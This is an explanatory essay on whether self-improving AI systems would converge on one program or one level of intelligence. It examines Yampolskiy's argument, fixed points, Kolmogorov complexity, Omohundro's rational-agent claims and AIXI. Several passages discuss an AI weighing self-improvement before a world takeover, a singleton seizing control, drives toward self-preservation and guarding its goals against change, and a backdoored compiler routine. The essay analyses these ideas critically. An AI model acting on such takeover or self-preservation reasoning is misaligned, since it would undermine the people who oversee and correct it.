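# Would Self-Improving AI Systems Converge on One Design or One Level of Intelligence?

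## What it means for self-improving systems to converge

In recursive self-improvement, a computer system improves itor builds a better successor, and each version is better than the last at making the next. The first system is called the seed AI. Most writing on the subject is about how fast this process would run. Less has been written about where it would end, and whether processes that began with different seed AIs would end in the same place.

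The basic argument comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he reasoned that once a machine is good enough at design, people can have it design a better one, and an "explosion" follows. The better-known version is in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting intelligence explosion would leave human intelligence far behind.

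The philosopher Toby Ord, who quotes this passage in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), points out that Good implicitly relies on repetition, in which one AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and each is better at AI research than its maker. Ord applies the term recursive self-improvement broadly, even to cases where people still do almost all the work or the gains soon fizzle out. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, uses a stricter definition that requires the system to get better at improving itself, so engineering a faster kind of memory counts but buying more memory does not.

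Good's argument implies that machines would become more intelligent, but not what design or level of intelligence they would end up with. Good knew this, and wrote of the principles on which later machines would work, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

Suppose several groups start with different seeds and let each system improve as far as it can. The systems might all arrive at one design, as Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, proposed in 2015. They might instead reach the same level of intelligence with different designs, because intelligence has a maximum. If intelligence has no maximum, there is no final level for them to share and no obvious reason for their designs to match.

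### Five ways to be the same

Two AI systems can be the same in several ways. They can have the same code, meaning the exact text of the program. For a neural network, the code has to include the weights, the numbers the network learned in training, because two copies of one program with different weights can behave very differently. Two systems can also have the same architecture, meaning the same parts connected in the same way. They can have the same internal representations, the patterns of activity by which a network encodes an input such as a photograph of a dog. They can behave the same, giving the same output for every input. Or they can have the same level of ability, meaning the same score over some range of tasks, given stated time and hardware.

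Identical code is the strongest of these forms of convergence. Two systems with the same code also have the same architecture, because an architecture is a coarser description of the code. If both copies run on the same inputs and hardware, with nothing random in the process, their representations, behaviour and ability will match too.

Systems with equal ability can still have different architectures. For example, suppose three programs add up the whole numbers from 1 to n. The first loops through the numbers and keeps a running total, the second calculates n\*(n+1)/2, and the third calculates (n\*n+n)/2. All three give the same answer for every n, such as 5,050 for n = 100. They have the same behaviour, and the same ability if ability means getting the right answer, but their architectures differ because only the first contains a loop.

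Any self-improving system would get rid of the loop because it is slow. At n = 1,000,000, the loop performs about a million additions, while either formula needs three operations. So a measure of ability that includes speed eliminates one design, but it doesn't distinguish between the two formulas. They are equally correct and equally fast, and each is nine characters long, but their code is different.

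Two systems can be equally able without behaving the same way. Two students can both score 80 out of 100 in an exam and miss different questions. But if every question has exactly one right answer, two students who score 100 must have given the same answers. Similarly, AI systems that reach the highest possible ability on a task would give the same answers if the task has a single best answer, but they could still differ on tasks such as writing essays or computer programs, where many answers can be equally good.

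A claim that two systems have reached the same level of intelligence is also incomplete unless it specifies which tasks count and how much each one counts. Yampolskiy asks how to compare two programs when one is better at chess and the other at poker. Their overall scores could be equal under one weighting of the two games and unequal under another.

### Fixed points

Fixed points are a standard mathematical tool for studying whether a repeated process leads to the same result from different starting points. A fixed point of a procedure f is a value x that the procedure leaves unchanged, so f(x) = x. For example, the rule "halve the number and add one" has a fixed point at 2. Starting from 10, it gives 6, 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 and so on towards 2. Starting from 0, it gives 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, also towards 2. Each step halves the remaining distance to 2, so the starting value matters less and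 less.

Some rules give different outcomes from different starting values. Under the rule "square the number", one half shrinks towards 0, 1 stays at 1, and 2 becomes 4, 16, 256 and grows without limit. This rule has two fixed points, 0 and 1. To show that a process converges, one therefore has to show that different starting values lead to the same fixed point, not just that a fixed point exists.

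For a self-improving system, the value is a whole design and the procedure is an attempt to improve it, so a fixed point is a design that the attempt leaves unchanged. It need not be the best possible design. Ed Boyden, a neuroengineer at MIT, suggested in MIT Technology Review in 2009 that a series of increasingly inventive intelligences could run into "the opposite of a singularity" if they invented technologies absorbing enough to hold their own attention. Such a society could settle into a fixed point far short of any maximum.

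Compilers are a more down-to-earth example. A compiler is a program that translates the source code programmers write into instructions a machine can execute. An optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so that they run faster, and because it is itself a program, it can process its own source code. In Yampolskiy's illustration, the first such pass makes the compiler perhaps 20% more efficient, the second adds 3%, and after a few more passes the gain is zero. These percentages are illustrative, not measured. If they are cuts in running time, a job that took 100 seconds would take 80 after the first pass and about 77.6 after the second.

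The gains run out because the optimised compiler, though faster, contains exactly the same optimisation techniques as before. Each pass applies the same procedure to code that the procedure has already optimised, so eventually there is nothing left for it to improve.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on recursive self-improvement, makes the same point in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008) with a financial example. Someone who earns $100,000 a year buys a single $10,000 bond, which pays $500 a year, and spends the $500. Their income rises to $100,500 and stays there. If they had instead started with $100,000 in bonds at 5% and reinvested 80% of the interest, their holding would have grown by 4% a year. Yudkowsky compares a self-optimising compiler to the single bond, which raises income only once.

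Shrinking gains do not prove that a system is approaching a fixed point. Gains of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never add up to more than 1, but gains of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, which also shrink towards zero, eventually add up to more than any given number. Someone who saw only the first few gains would have trouble telling whether the total has a limit.

### Two compilers and one source

The compiler that optimises itself is an example of a single process that reaches a point where it stops changing, and a small change to the example shows two processes reaching the same end point.

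Let S be the source code of a new compiler, written in the language it compiles. Two teams each have an older compiler for that language, A and B, and the compilers have nothing in common internally. In the first round, each team compiles S with its own compiler. A produces a program A₁, and B produces a program B₁. The two files differ because A and B choose different machine instructions to express the same source. But both are faithful translations of S, so A₁ and B₁ already behave the same way.

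In the second round each team compiles S again, this time with its new compiler. A₁ takes in S and produces A₂; B₁ takes in S and produces B₂. Now A₁ and B₁ carry out the same procedure, and they have received the same input, so they must give the same output. Write s for the procedure that S describes, and the whole argument fits on one line:

A₂ = s(S) = B₂

The files can match bit for bit because the middle expression contains neither A nor B, so the result doesn't depend on the starting compiler. Behaviour converged after one round and code after two. A third round changes nothing, because A₂ also carries out s, so compiling S with it gives s(S), which is A₂ again.

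This works only if compilation is deterministic, meaning that the same input always gives the same output, with no time stamp or random number added to the file. Both teams must also use the same settings and libraries and build for the same kind of machine. The compilers must be correct, at least on S.

The last condition matters more than it may seem. If A contains a hidden routine that recognises S and inserts a copy of itself into whatever A makes from S, then A₁ and every later version will also contain the routine, although S has no trace of it. The process still reaches a fixed point, but a different one from B's, because the routine from the starting compiler persists.

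Software projects rely on this in practice. GCC, a widely used free compiler, builds itself in stages, each with the compiler from the stage before, and its build guide calls for comparing stage 2 with stage 3. A mismatch normally means that the stage 2 compiler has compiled GCC incorrectly, which the guide treats as a potentially serious bug. On a few systems the files always look different, a failure of determinism that makes the comparison useless. Because the test begins with one compiler, it can confirm that the output has stopped changing but not that a different starting compiler would have produced the same result, so a compiler containing the hidden routine would pass.

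The programming language Go comes closer to the two-team experiment. Its developers announced on The Go Blog in 2023 that version 1.21.0 was the first whose official files anyone could rebuild exactly from source. A Go developer tried every release from 1.17 onward as the starting compiler on one type of Mac before asking the public to report any differences. The Go project also repeats the rebuild every day and publishes the results (Go, 2026). Those starting compilers are all versions of Go, though, so they could share a flaw. Volunteers rebuilt Mes, a small C compiler, identically with different compilers, but the programmer David Wheeler (2020) similarly notes in *GNU Mes rebuild is definitely an application of DDC!* that the starting compilers were not as diverse as one might like.

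A and B did not affect the result because both teams started with the same source, S, which came from outside both compilers and which neither could alter. If each compiler had written its own successor's source, the first round would have produced two different texts, and nothing in the argument implies that later rounds would have made them match. Repetition removes the influence of the starting point only if something else fixes the target.

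### Shortest programs

Self-improving AI systems would have no shared source text, because they rewrite their own source. If they are to converge regardless of where they start, something else must make them do so. One candidate is a rule that picks one program from all the programs that can do a job, such as "take the shortest". Yampolskiy's proposal relies on a rule of this kind. Defining "shortest" precisely requires two ideas from the theory of computation.

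A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape according to a fixed table of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine. Given a description of a machine and that machine's input, it produces what that machine would have produced. A laptop does much the same when it emulates a 1980s games console, treating the console's game as data and responding as the console would have. With unlimited memory, the laptop could imitate any computer this way.

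The Kolmogorov complexity of an output is the length of the shortest program that produces it on a chosen universal machine. For a machine U and an output x,

K_U(x) = the length of the shortest program p such that U(p) = x.

The Python program `print("01"*500000)` produces a million-digit string that repeats 01 half a million times, so the string's complexity in Python is at most 18 characters, the length of the program. A record of a million coin tosses is just as long but almost certainly has no such short program, because few strings can be shortened much. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits.

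The value of K depends on the choice of machine. In a language with a one-letter command for "print the first million digits of pi", those digits have a complexity of one letter, while Python needs a longer program. Any universal machine can run a translator for any other, so two machines' values for K differ by at most the length of a translator, however long the output is. That difference is negligible for very long outputs, but it can reverse the order of two programs of similar length, so the shortest program on one machine may not be the shortest on another. Two programs can also tie, as with the two nine-character formulas.

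Finding the shortest program is also difficult, because no program can compute K for every string. If one could, a short program could use it to search through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That short program, well under a million bits long, would then have printed a string that no program under a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. A system could therefore be running the shortest program for its task and have no general way to confirm it.

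## Yampolskiy's argument that all self-improving systems become one program

Yampolskiy's 2015 argument uses the rule "take the shortest program" to give self-improving systems a common target. It fills only a few lines of a paper that is mostly about obstacles to self-improvement, and *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) cites the paper for those obstacles. In steps, the argument is:

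1. Intelligence has a maximum.
2. Self-improving systems with different seeds all reach that maximum, probably by different routes.
3. Each system then tries to become faster, and does so by making its source code smaller.
4. Each eventually finds the smallest program that has the maximum ability.

Yampolskiy concludes that all self-improving systems become the same program. He expects it to be a practically computable agent similar to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no real computer can run. He adds that a sufficiently smart system might deduce the design immediately from basic physics and Kolmogorov complexity, without having to search for it.

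Yampolskiy titles this passage "RSI Convergence Theorem" (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement), but in the text he calls the claim an intuition, a hypothesis and a "theory". He offers a thought experiment but no proof.

He also names three exceptions. Systems may not converge if intelligence has no upper limit. They will not converge if many programs have the maximum ability and are equally short, or if the systems are specialists, each optimised for a different environment.

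Once the exceptions are ruled out by assumption, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. If there is exactly one smallest program with the maximum ability, and every system finds it, then every system has the same program. The premise that every system would find it still needs an argument.

Yampolskiy concludes that self-improving systems would converge on one "software architecture", but his four steps, if they worked, would show that the systems converge on identical code. Systems could share an architecture without having identical code. Most programmers, for example, would say that the two nine-character formulas for adding up whole numbers have the same design, although their code differs. But programs of equal length can also differ in design, so a tie in length would not guarantee a single architecture.

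### Whether every system would reach a maximum

Yampolskiy leaves the first premise open. He reports the view that intelligence has a limit and that minds at the limit differ only in speed and information. He also reports the opposite view, that intelligence has no limit because it is the ability to find patterns, and a pattern can always have more variables. He expects the debate to last until someone finds an insurmountable obstacle or builds a working system.

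The premise also fits badly with his definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires that returns not diminish and that improvements become more substantial over time. A process that kept improving this way would never settle. He also says that an upper bound may limit any system to a finite number of rewrites, so the definition and the argument can both hold only if the growing gains eventually stop.

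Yampolskiy's strongest argument for a maximum level of intelligence is that computation needs matter, and the universe has a limited supply. But this limit depends on how much matter a system has, so two systems with different amounts of hardware would have different limits. Nothing in the argument implies that all systems would have the same amount.

The second premise has a problem with fixed points. Yampolskiy observes that the range of possible designs may contain local maxima, meaning designs that are better than every small variation on them but worse than some very different design. A system at a local maximum would have to become less intelligent for a while to improve further. If it does not, it stays at that maximum, and the seed will have determined which maximum that is. In the same paragraph as the convergence claim, Yampolskiy writes that the space of minds probably has stable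 attractors both below and above the human level. An attractor is a region that a process cannot leave once it has entered, so if there are several, different seeds can end in different ones.

A system might also stop on purpose. Turchin (2018), in *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI and their Implications for AI Safety*, considers an AI that wants to take over the world and must decide whether to improve itself first. It will not if

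p₁ > p₂ × p₃,

where p₁ is its chance of success as it is, p₂ its chance after extensive self-improvement, and p₃ the chance that the improvement does not destroy it. With illustrative values of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.45, so the AI leaves itself alone. Its stopping point depends on its goal, its rivals and how dangerous a rewrite is, and all of these can vary from one seed to another.

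### Short programs and fast programs

The third step assumes that smaller code runs faster. Sometimes it does, because a smaller program may fit into a processor's fastest memory. But smaller code is often slower, and prime numbers give a simple example.

Suppose a program must say whether a whole number from 2 to a million is prime. It could store the answers in a table, with one bit for each number, which takes about 125,000 bytes. Each answer then needs a single lookup. Or it could work out the answer each time with this Python expression, which is 39 characters long:

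`all(n%d for d in range(2,int(n**.5)+1))`

The expression divides n by every whole number from 2 up to the square root of n and checks that none divides it evenly. It is about 3,000 times shorter than the table. For 999,983, the largest prime below a million, it performs 998 divisions, while the table needs one lookup. A system optimizing for speed, with enough memory, would keep the table.

One way to repair the step is to count both length and time. The computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed a measure that adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of its running time, so doubling the time adds as much as one extra bit of code. Lower scores are better, and the short expression scores about 322, compared with a million for the table. This repair gives systems a common target only if they all weigh length against time in the same way. A system that answers a billion questions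 a day has reason to accept far more than one extra bit of code to halve its running time.

Omohundro (2007), in *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, gave a more plausible rule for how a self-improving system would divide up its resources. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher whose company was working on self-improving software, compared the problem to fitting a heart and lungs into one body. If a little more space for the heart would help more than the same space does in the lungs, the heart should grow. At the best division, the last unit of space is worth the same everywhere. For a system that divides a fixed total among parts x₁, x₂ and so on, with overall benefit U, this means

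∂U/∂x₁ = ∂U/∂x₂ = …

Omohundro applied the principle to code as well as memory. A system following it shortens a block of code only until the harm from shortening it further would outweigh the benefit. That point depends on the hardware and the system's goals. Yampolskiy describes the principle earlier in his paper but doesn't connect it to code length there.

So the third step holds only in a limited form. Self-improving systems have a reason to remove waste, such as code that never runs or a loop that a formula could replace. Removing waste narrows the range of designs but doesn't reduce it to one.

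### Finding the smallest program

Even a system that did aim for the smallest program would have trouble identifying it, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable and abilities are harder to check than outputs. Yampolskiy himself cites Rice's theorem, by which no general test can establish whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behavior. Being highly intelligent is such a property, so a system has no general method for deciding whether an arbitrary short program has the maximum ability.

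A good reply is that Yampolskiy needs the systems only to find the smallest program, not to prove that they have found it. A system could run all possible programs in parallel, a few steps of each at a time, and keep the shortest one that has so far passed a fixed list of tests. If any program passes, this procedure eventually settles on the shortest one that does, because only finitely many programs are shorter than the first to pass. But the system would have no way to confirm that it had finished, because a shorter candidate might still be running.

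A time limit removes that uncertainty. If every candidate that runs for more than an hour is rejected, the search is finite and a system could complete it in principle, but it is far too large to finish in practice. There are about 10³⁰¹ strings of 1,000 bits, which is only 125 characters of text, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A real system would have to use insight to find short programs, and systems with different insights could stop at different ones.

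Small changes in ability take many tests to detect. Turchin cites a chess programmer's estimate that confirming a one per cent improvement in a chess program takes more than 10,000 games, with a result such as 5,050 wins to 4,950. Even more games are probably needed, because if two equally strong programs played 10,000 games with no draws, luck alone would typically move the number of wins by about 50 either way. Two systems could therefore each fall slightly short of the maximum ability after shortening their code, without their tests detecting the loss.

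Yampolskiy's list of exceptions also omits the choice of reference machine, which could leave systems on different hardware with different code even if each succeeded completely.

The argument shows only that two systems would find the same program if they had the same tests, time limit, reference machine and tie-breaking rule, and enough time to search everything. The two compiler teams had a similar advantage because they shared the source, S.

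### Goals and memories

Suppose one seed AI's goal is to win chess games and another's is to make paper clips. If the goal is part of the code, the two final programs will differ at least in that part, however short they become. Earlier in the paper, Yampolskiy asks whether some parts of a self-improving system, such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies new versions, must stay the same across generations. If so, every final program contains a piece of its seed, much as a compiler with a hidden routine passes that routine to the compilers it builds.

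The chess player and the paper clip maker could still run the same program if it were a general planner that read its goal as an input. But shrinking the code works against this, because a system that will only ever have one goal can delete whatever that goal does not require, and a system with another goal can delete something else. Turchin argues that an AI will improve its ability to reach its own goal rather than its general intelligence, so a paper clip maker would neglect the skills needed for writing verse. The pressure that Yampolskiy relies on to make systems converge could therefore make them diverge, unless something forces them to keep abilities they never use.

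Memory is a separate problem. If one copy of a program has ten years of hospital records in memory and another has ten years of shipping records, the two will answer a question about a patient's fever differently, even though their code is identical.

The line between code and memory is also partly a matter of choice. A universal Turing machine can run any program, so any two AI systems could have "the same code" if that machine counts as the code and everything else as data. The claim that systems converge in code is therefore substantial only if it also covers much of what they have stored.

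Turchin replied to the convergence claim by arguing that, if a best architecture exists, two AIs may differ only in their resources and knowledge. The bigger AI would also be smarter, because resources ultimately depend on energy and matter, while unique knowledge would give only a temporary advantage. The AIs would then converge in design but not in level of intelligence, a combination that Yampolskiy does not consider.

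Other parts of Turchin's paper count against even that much. Turchin expects AIs with similar general intelligence to have different strengths, depending on their architecture, so that they could trade and catch each other's errors. One AI might solve ten out of ten tasks of difficulty 100, and another nine out of ten of difficulty 110. Their averages are almost equal, but the first would be better for driving a car and the second for scientific research. If both kinds of work continue, there is demand for both designs.

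### Omohundro's rational agents

Omohundro proposed a weaker form of convergence eight years before Yampolskiy. In *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on microeconomics. On this view, whether a system starts as a neural network, a theorem prover or an evolutionary algorithm, it will end up in what his 2007 talk called a "small class of rational economic systems".

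A rational economic agent has a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the agent values it, and a set of probabilities, which represent its beliefs. For each act a, it adds up the utilities of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities, and chooses the act with the highest total:

EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(result of a in state s)

The theory specifies how the agent decides but not its utility function. One agent may seek wealth and another world peace. Both would confirm Omohundro's claim, even if they shared no goals or code.

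His argument starts from vulnerabilities, his term for ways of losing resources for no benefit. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley can drive in circles for ever, wasting time and fuel. Evolution removes such weaknesses only where animals encounter them. Omohundro recalls a bird that attacked its own reflection in a shiny car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had not evolved among car bumpers. A self-improving system could examine its own structure and remove weaknesses before anything exploited them. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, adds that this holds only if removing them does not take too many resources.

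Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a coherence argument, and they disagree about how much it proves. The mathematics behind it is a theorem by von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. An agent's preferences fit the expected-utility formula if and only if they satisfy four axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
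- **Independence:** if it prefers A to B, it still does when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other gamble is worse.

The theorem contains nothing about losses or exploitation. Thornley (2023) points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that Omohundro claimed to derive the theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities but overlooked completeness and continuity.

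Completeness is the main point of dispute. Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still has none when a dollar is added to the egg. The agent has a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, because an indifferent agent would prefer the egg with the dollar. Someone could try to exploit this gap by offering the album for the agent's egg, then offering the egg back for the album plus a dollar. If the agent accepts both trades, it ends up with the same egg and one dollar less.

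But its preferences do not require it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes that the agent never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up the egg would then refuse the egg minus a dollar. If the agent's strict preferences are transitive, and it knows which trades are coming and can plan ahead, this policy protects it from all exploitation of this kind and never requires it to act against a preference. The agent could therefore avoid such exploitation without being an expected-utility maximiser.

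The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, by contrast, argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that rationality requires all four axioms. A money pump is a series of trades that leaves an agent paying for something it could have kept for free. Thornley replies that Gustafsson's arguments rest on assumptions an advanced AI need not satisfy, and that those for the other three axioms assume completeness.

Adam Bales, a philosopher then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, takes a position between them in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (2023). Bales suspects that the argument for completeness does work as a prediction of how AI systems would behave, but finds no such argument for continuity. An agent that violates continuity might pay a penny to avoid an arbitrarily small risk, which may be odd but is not a guaranteed loss.

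Bales also doubts that an advanced AI would remove every weakness. Company boards vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences, yet boards have survived competition. A weakness does no harm if nobody can exploit it, and removing it takes effort and computing power that could be used elsewhere. Bales concludes that the risk of exploitation may move AI systems closer to maximising expected utility without making them do so fully.

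That modest conclusion seems right, but it does little to support Yampolskiy's argument. Bales considers systems that act *as if* they maximised expected utility, whatever their internal structure, so a lookup table and a planner could both qualify. Thornley's policy even makes behaviour depend on history. Suppose two copies of the same agent both own the wedding album, but only one gave up the egg to get it. If both are offered the egg minus a dollar in exchange for the album, the copy that gave up the egg must refuse, while the other may accept.

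### What would follow if the systems did converge

Yampolskiy argues that convergence would have three consequences. The first is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a singleton, a single decision-making agent in control of everything. Identical code is not enough to produce a singleton. For example, two copies of a chess program will try to beat each other, because each aims to win for its own side. Turchin warns that an AI's copies may start to fight, so the AI would need a way to control them and a theory of decision-making that lets it expect them to cooperate.

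A singleton also doesn't require identical code. One system could become a singleton by getting far enough ahead to prevent any rival from arising, even if no other system ever converged with it. A system could also yield to another with different code if they had the same goal. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* describes such a case, in which the less capable of two AIs with the same goals decides to destroy itself so that the stronger one can take control.

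A singleton therefore depends more on shared goals than on shared code. Yampolskiy added the assumption of shared goals in a conference version of the paper, *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI*, which postulates that goals will also converge because of "basic economic drives" such as gathering resources and self-preservation. The idea of these drives comes from Omohundro, who argued that they would help with almost any goal. *AI prediction case study 5* finds strong evidence in Omohundro's work that an AI could develop such drives, but distinguishes this from the stronger claim that it very likely would.

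Even if the stronger claim were true, systems would not necessarily share a final goal. Gathering resources is a means to an end, and two systems that need the same resources for different ends have a reason to fight over them. Omohundro also argued that an AI would protect its utility function from change, because a later version with other goals would not pursue its current ones. He allowed a few exceptions, such as an AI that adds a desire for revenge to its goals and reveals it to deter attackers.

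Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) build on that kind of exception. They argue that an AI might change its goals to become better at bargaining, making promises or resisting blackmail, and that AIs in highly competitive environments might end up with nearly the same utility function. This gives AIs a stronger reason to adopt similar goals than the drives alone do, but only if rivals can observe one another's goals. Even then, the AIs might remain separate agents if each one's goals still favour its own interests.

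The second consequence is that systems too far apart to communicate could cooperate. Yampolskiy suggests that converged systems would realise they were the same agent and could perfectly simulate each other's future behaviour. Decision theorists call such cooperation acausal, because neither side's action causes the other's.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two distant systems each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Two identical deterministic programs with identical inputs must make the same choice, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, and a program that takes this into account will cooperate.

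Two systems running identical code would make the same choice, but they would not necessarily cooperate. A program might reason that its choice cannot affect a distant machine, and that defecting yields more whatever the other does (5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if it defects). Two copies of that program would both defect. Cooperation requires a program that treats its own choice as evidence of what its twin will choose. The inputs must also match in every way that affects the decision, which is a demanding condition for systems that developed in different galaxies.

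A program that does reason this way may do better by cooperating even if the other system has different code. Let q be the probability that the other system makes the same choice. Cooperating then earns 3q points on average, and defecting earns q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Cooperating is better whenever q is above 5/7, or about 71%. Systems with different code but similar ways of making decisions could pass that threshold.

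The claim of perfect simulation is harder to defend. Earlier in the same paper, Yampolskiy argues that a system needs all of its memory to model itself and would have no room left to record the result. Another system of equal size, including its memories, would be just as hard to model. The systems would also need reason to believe that they had both converged, but neither could in general prove that its own program was the shortest.

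Third, Yampolskiy suggests that humanity may be on a much slower path to the same end point. If so, we could study a converged system to learn our destiny, our purpose and our "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly.

This claim requires much more than identical code, and it conflicts with the best defence of convergence. Systems with different goals can share the final program if it takes its goal as an input, but then the program contains no purpose to discover. If the goal is part of the program, there may be a purpose to find, but systems that start with different goals no longer end up with the same code. Yampolskiy would have to show that all goals, including human ones, become the same goal as intelligence increases. Neither shared drives to survive and gather resources nor a preference for short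 programs establishes that.

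## AIXI as the most intelligent possible agent

Yampolskiy expected self-improving systems to end up as a computable program similar to AIXI, the ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000. AIXI gets the highest possible score on a formal measure of intelligence, so it is an obvious candidate for the endpoint of self-improvement, even if real systems could only approach it. But it can be a single endpoint only if there is just one AIXI.

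*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) starts with an agent that interacts with its environment in cycles. In each cycle, the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The environment is everything outside the agent, so it could be a chess opponent or a hospital ward. The agent does not know in advance how its environment works, and it aims to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

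AIXI chooses each action in four steps:

1. It considers every computable environment, meaning every environment that some program could simulate, and keeps those consistent with its history of actions, observations and rewards.
2. It gives each remaining environment a weight of 2 to the power of minus the length of its shortest program in bits, so one extra bit halves the weight.
3. For each possible plan, it works out the future reward that the plan would bring in each environment, multiplies it by the environment's weight and adds up the results.
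4. It takes the first action of the plan with the highest total, observes what happens and starts again.

A plan includes what to do after each possible observation. If an environment involves chance, AIXI gives it less weight when the history was unlikely in that environment, and discards it only when the history was impossible there.

The weights are a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gives the example of a test question that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The rule 2k gives 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits all four numbers, but it gives 58. AIXI would give more weight to 10 because the rule 2k has a much shorter program.

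AIXI needs no separate rule for when to explore. If an unfamiliar action is likely to reveal something that brings more reward later, plans that include it have higher expected total reward. But no real computer can run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many environments and no program can compute all their weights.

### A score for every agent

Legg and Hutter used the same weights to define the intelligence of any agent, whether it is a person, a chess program or AIXI itself:

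Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ, and the symbols have these meanings:

- Υ(π), pronounced "upsilon of pi", is the intelligence of the agent π.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment μ, the length of its shortest program on a chosen universal Turing machine.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ.

Legg and Hutter allow only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1. Without such a limit, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many cycles are counted. An agent that earns 0.9 in every cycle has 90 after 100 cycles. An agent that explores for 80 cycles at 0.2 each, and then earns 1 per cycle, has 36. After 1,000 cycles the explorer is ahead, by 936 to 900.

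Here is a toy version of the score. An agent has two buttons, left and right, and presses twice. Only three environments exist:

- L pays 1/2 for each press of the left button. Its shortest program has 1 bit, so its weight is 1/2.
- R pays 1/2 for each press of the right button. Its shortest program has 3 bits, so its weight is 1/8.
- D, for delay, pays nothing for the first press. If that press was on the right, the second press pays 1, whichever button it is. If it was on the left, the second press pays nothing. The shortest program has 4 bits, so the weight is 1/16.

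The best plan that begins on the left is to press left again if the first press pays, and otherwise to switch to the right. It collects 1 in L, 1/2 in R and nothing in D, so its score is

1/2 × 1 + 1/8 × 1/2 + 1/16 × 0 = 9/16.

The best plan that begins on the right switches to the left if the first press pays nothing. It collects 1/2 in L and 1 in both R and D, for a score of 7/16. AIXI therefore presses left first. Three less clever agents give a comparison:

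| Agent | Reward in L | Reward in R | Reward in D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left first, then adapts | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 9/16 |
| Always left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 8/16 |
| Right first, then adapts | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 7/16 |
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5.5/16 |
| Always right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3/16 |

The weights add up to 11/16, but no agent can score that much, because an agent must press left first to get the full reward in L and right first to get it in R. The highest possible score is 9/16.

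The toy score must have a maximum because there are only finitely many plans. A maximum is harder to prove when there are infinitely many environments and no last cycle. The score can't exceed 1, since the weights add up to at most 1 and so do the rewards in each environment. But that doesn't guarantee that any agent achieves a highest score, because scores could keep rising toward a limit without reaching it, as 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on rise toward 1. A best plan does exist if an agent has finitely many possible actions and observations in each cycle and rewards in the distant future count for very little. In that case only the early part of a plan matters much, and that part can take only finitely many forms.

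AIXI has the maximum score by definition, because it chooses the plan that maximises the sum the score measures. But it is best only on average across environments, with simple ones weighted most heavily, and other agents can do better in particular environments. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a questioner points to one $10 note after another and asks "Yes or no?" Each "yes" wins the note, until the player is shot for the thirteenth. A player intelligent enough to notice the pattern keeps saying "yes" and dies, while one that misses it may survive.

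That averaging also makes the score a poor measure of whether two systems have converged. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on its performance in the others. Two agents could therefore have nearly equal scores but differ enormously in what they can do in complex environments.

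Another problem is that AIXI is defined as a rule for choosing actions, without any code. Systems that converged on it would behave alike but could have different architectures. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026), for example, presents a universal agent that estimates its future reward instead of modeling its environment. Goals can differ too. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the reward with a utility function over whole histories, which turns AIXI into a family of agents, one for each suitable function.

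### A society of AIXIs

In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012), AIXI is the end point of an evolutionary process. Hutter imagines a virtual world of software agents where computing power keeps growing, but the agents use up all there is and so compete for it. Agents that want more of it, and are good at getting it, spread while the others die out. Intelligence helps them compete, so it rises, and the population should converge to "a society of AIXIs", by which Hutter expects agents that come as close to AIXI as their computing power allows.

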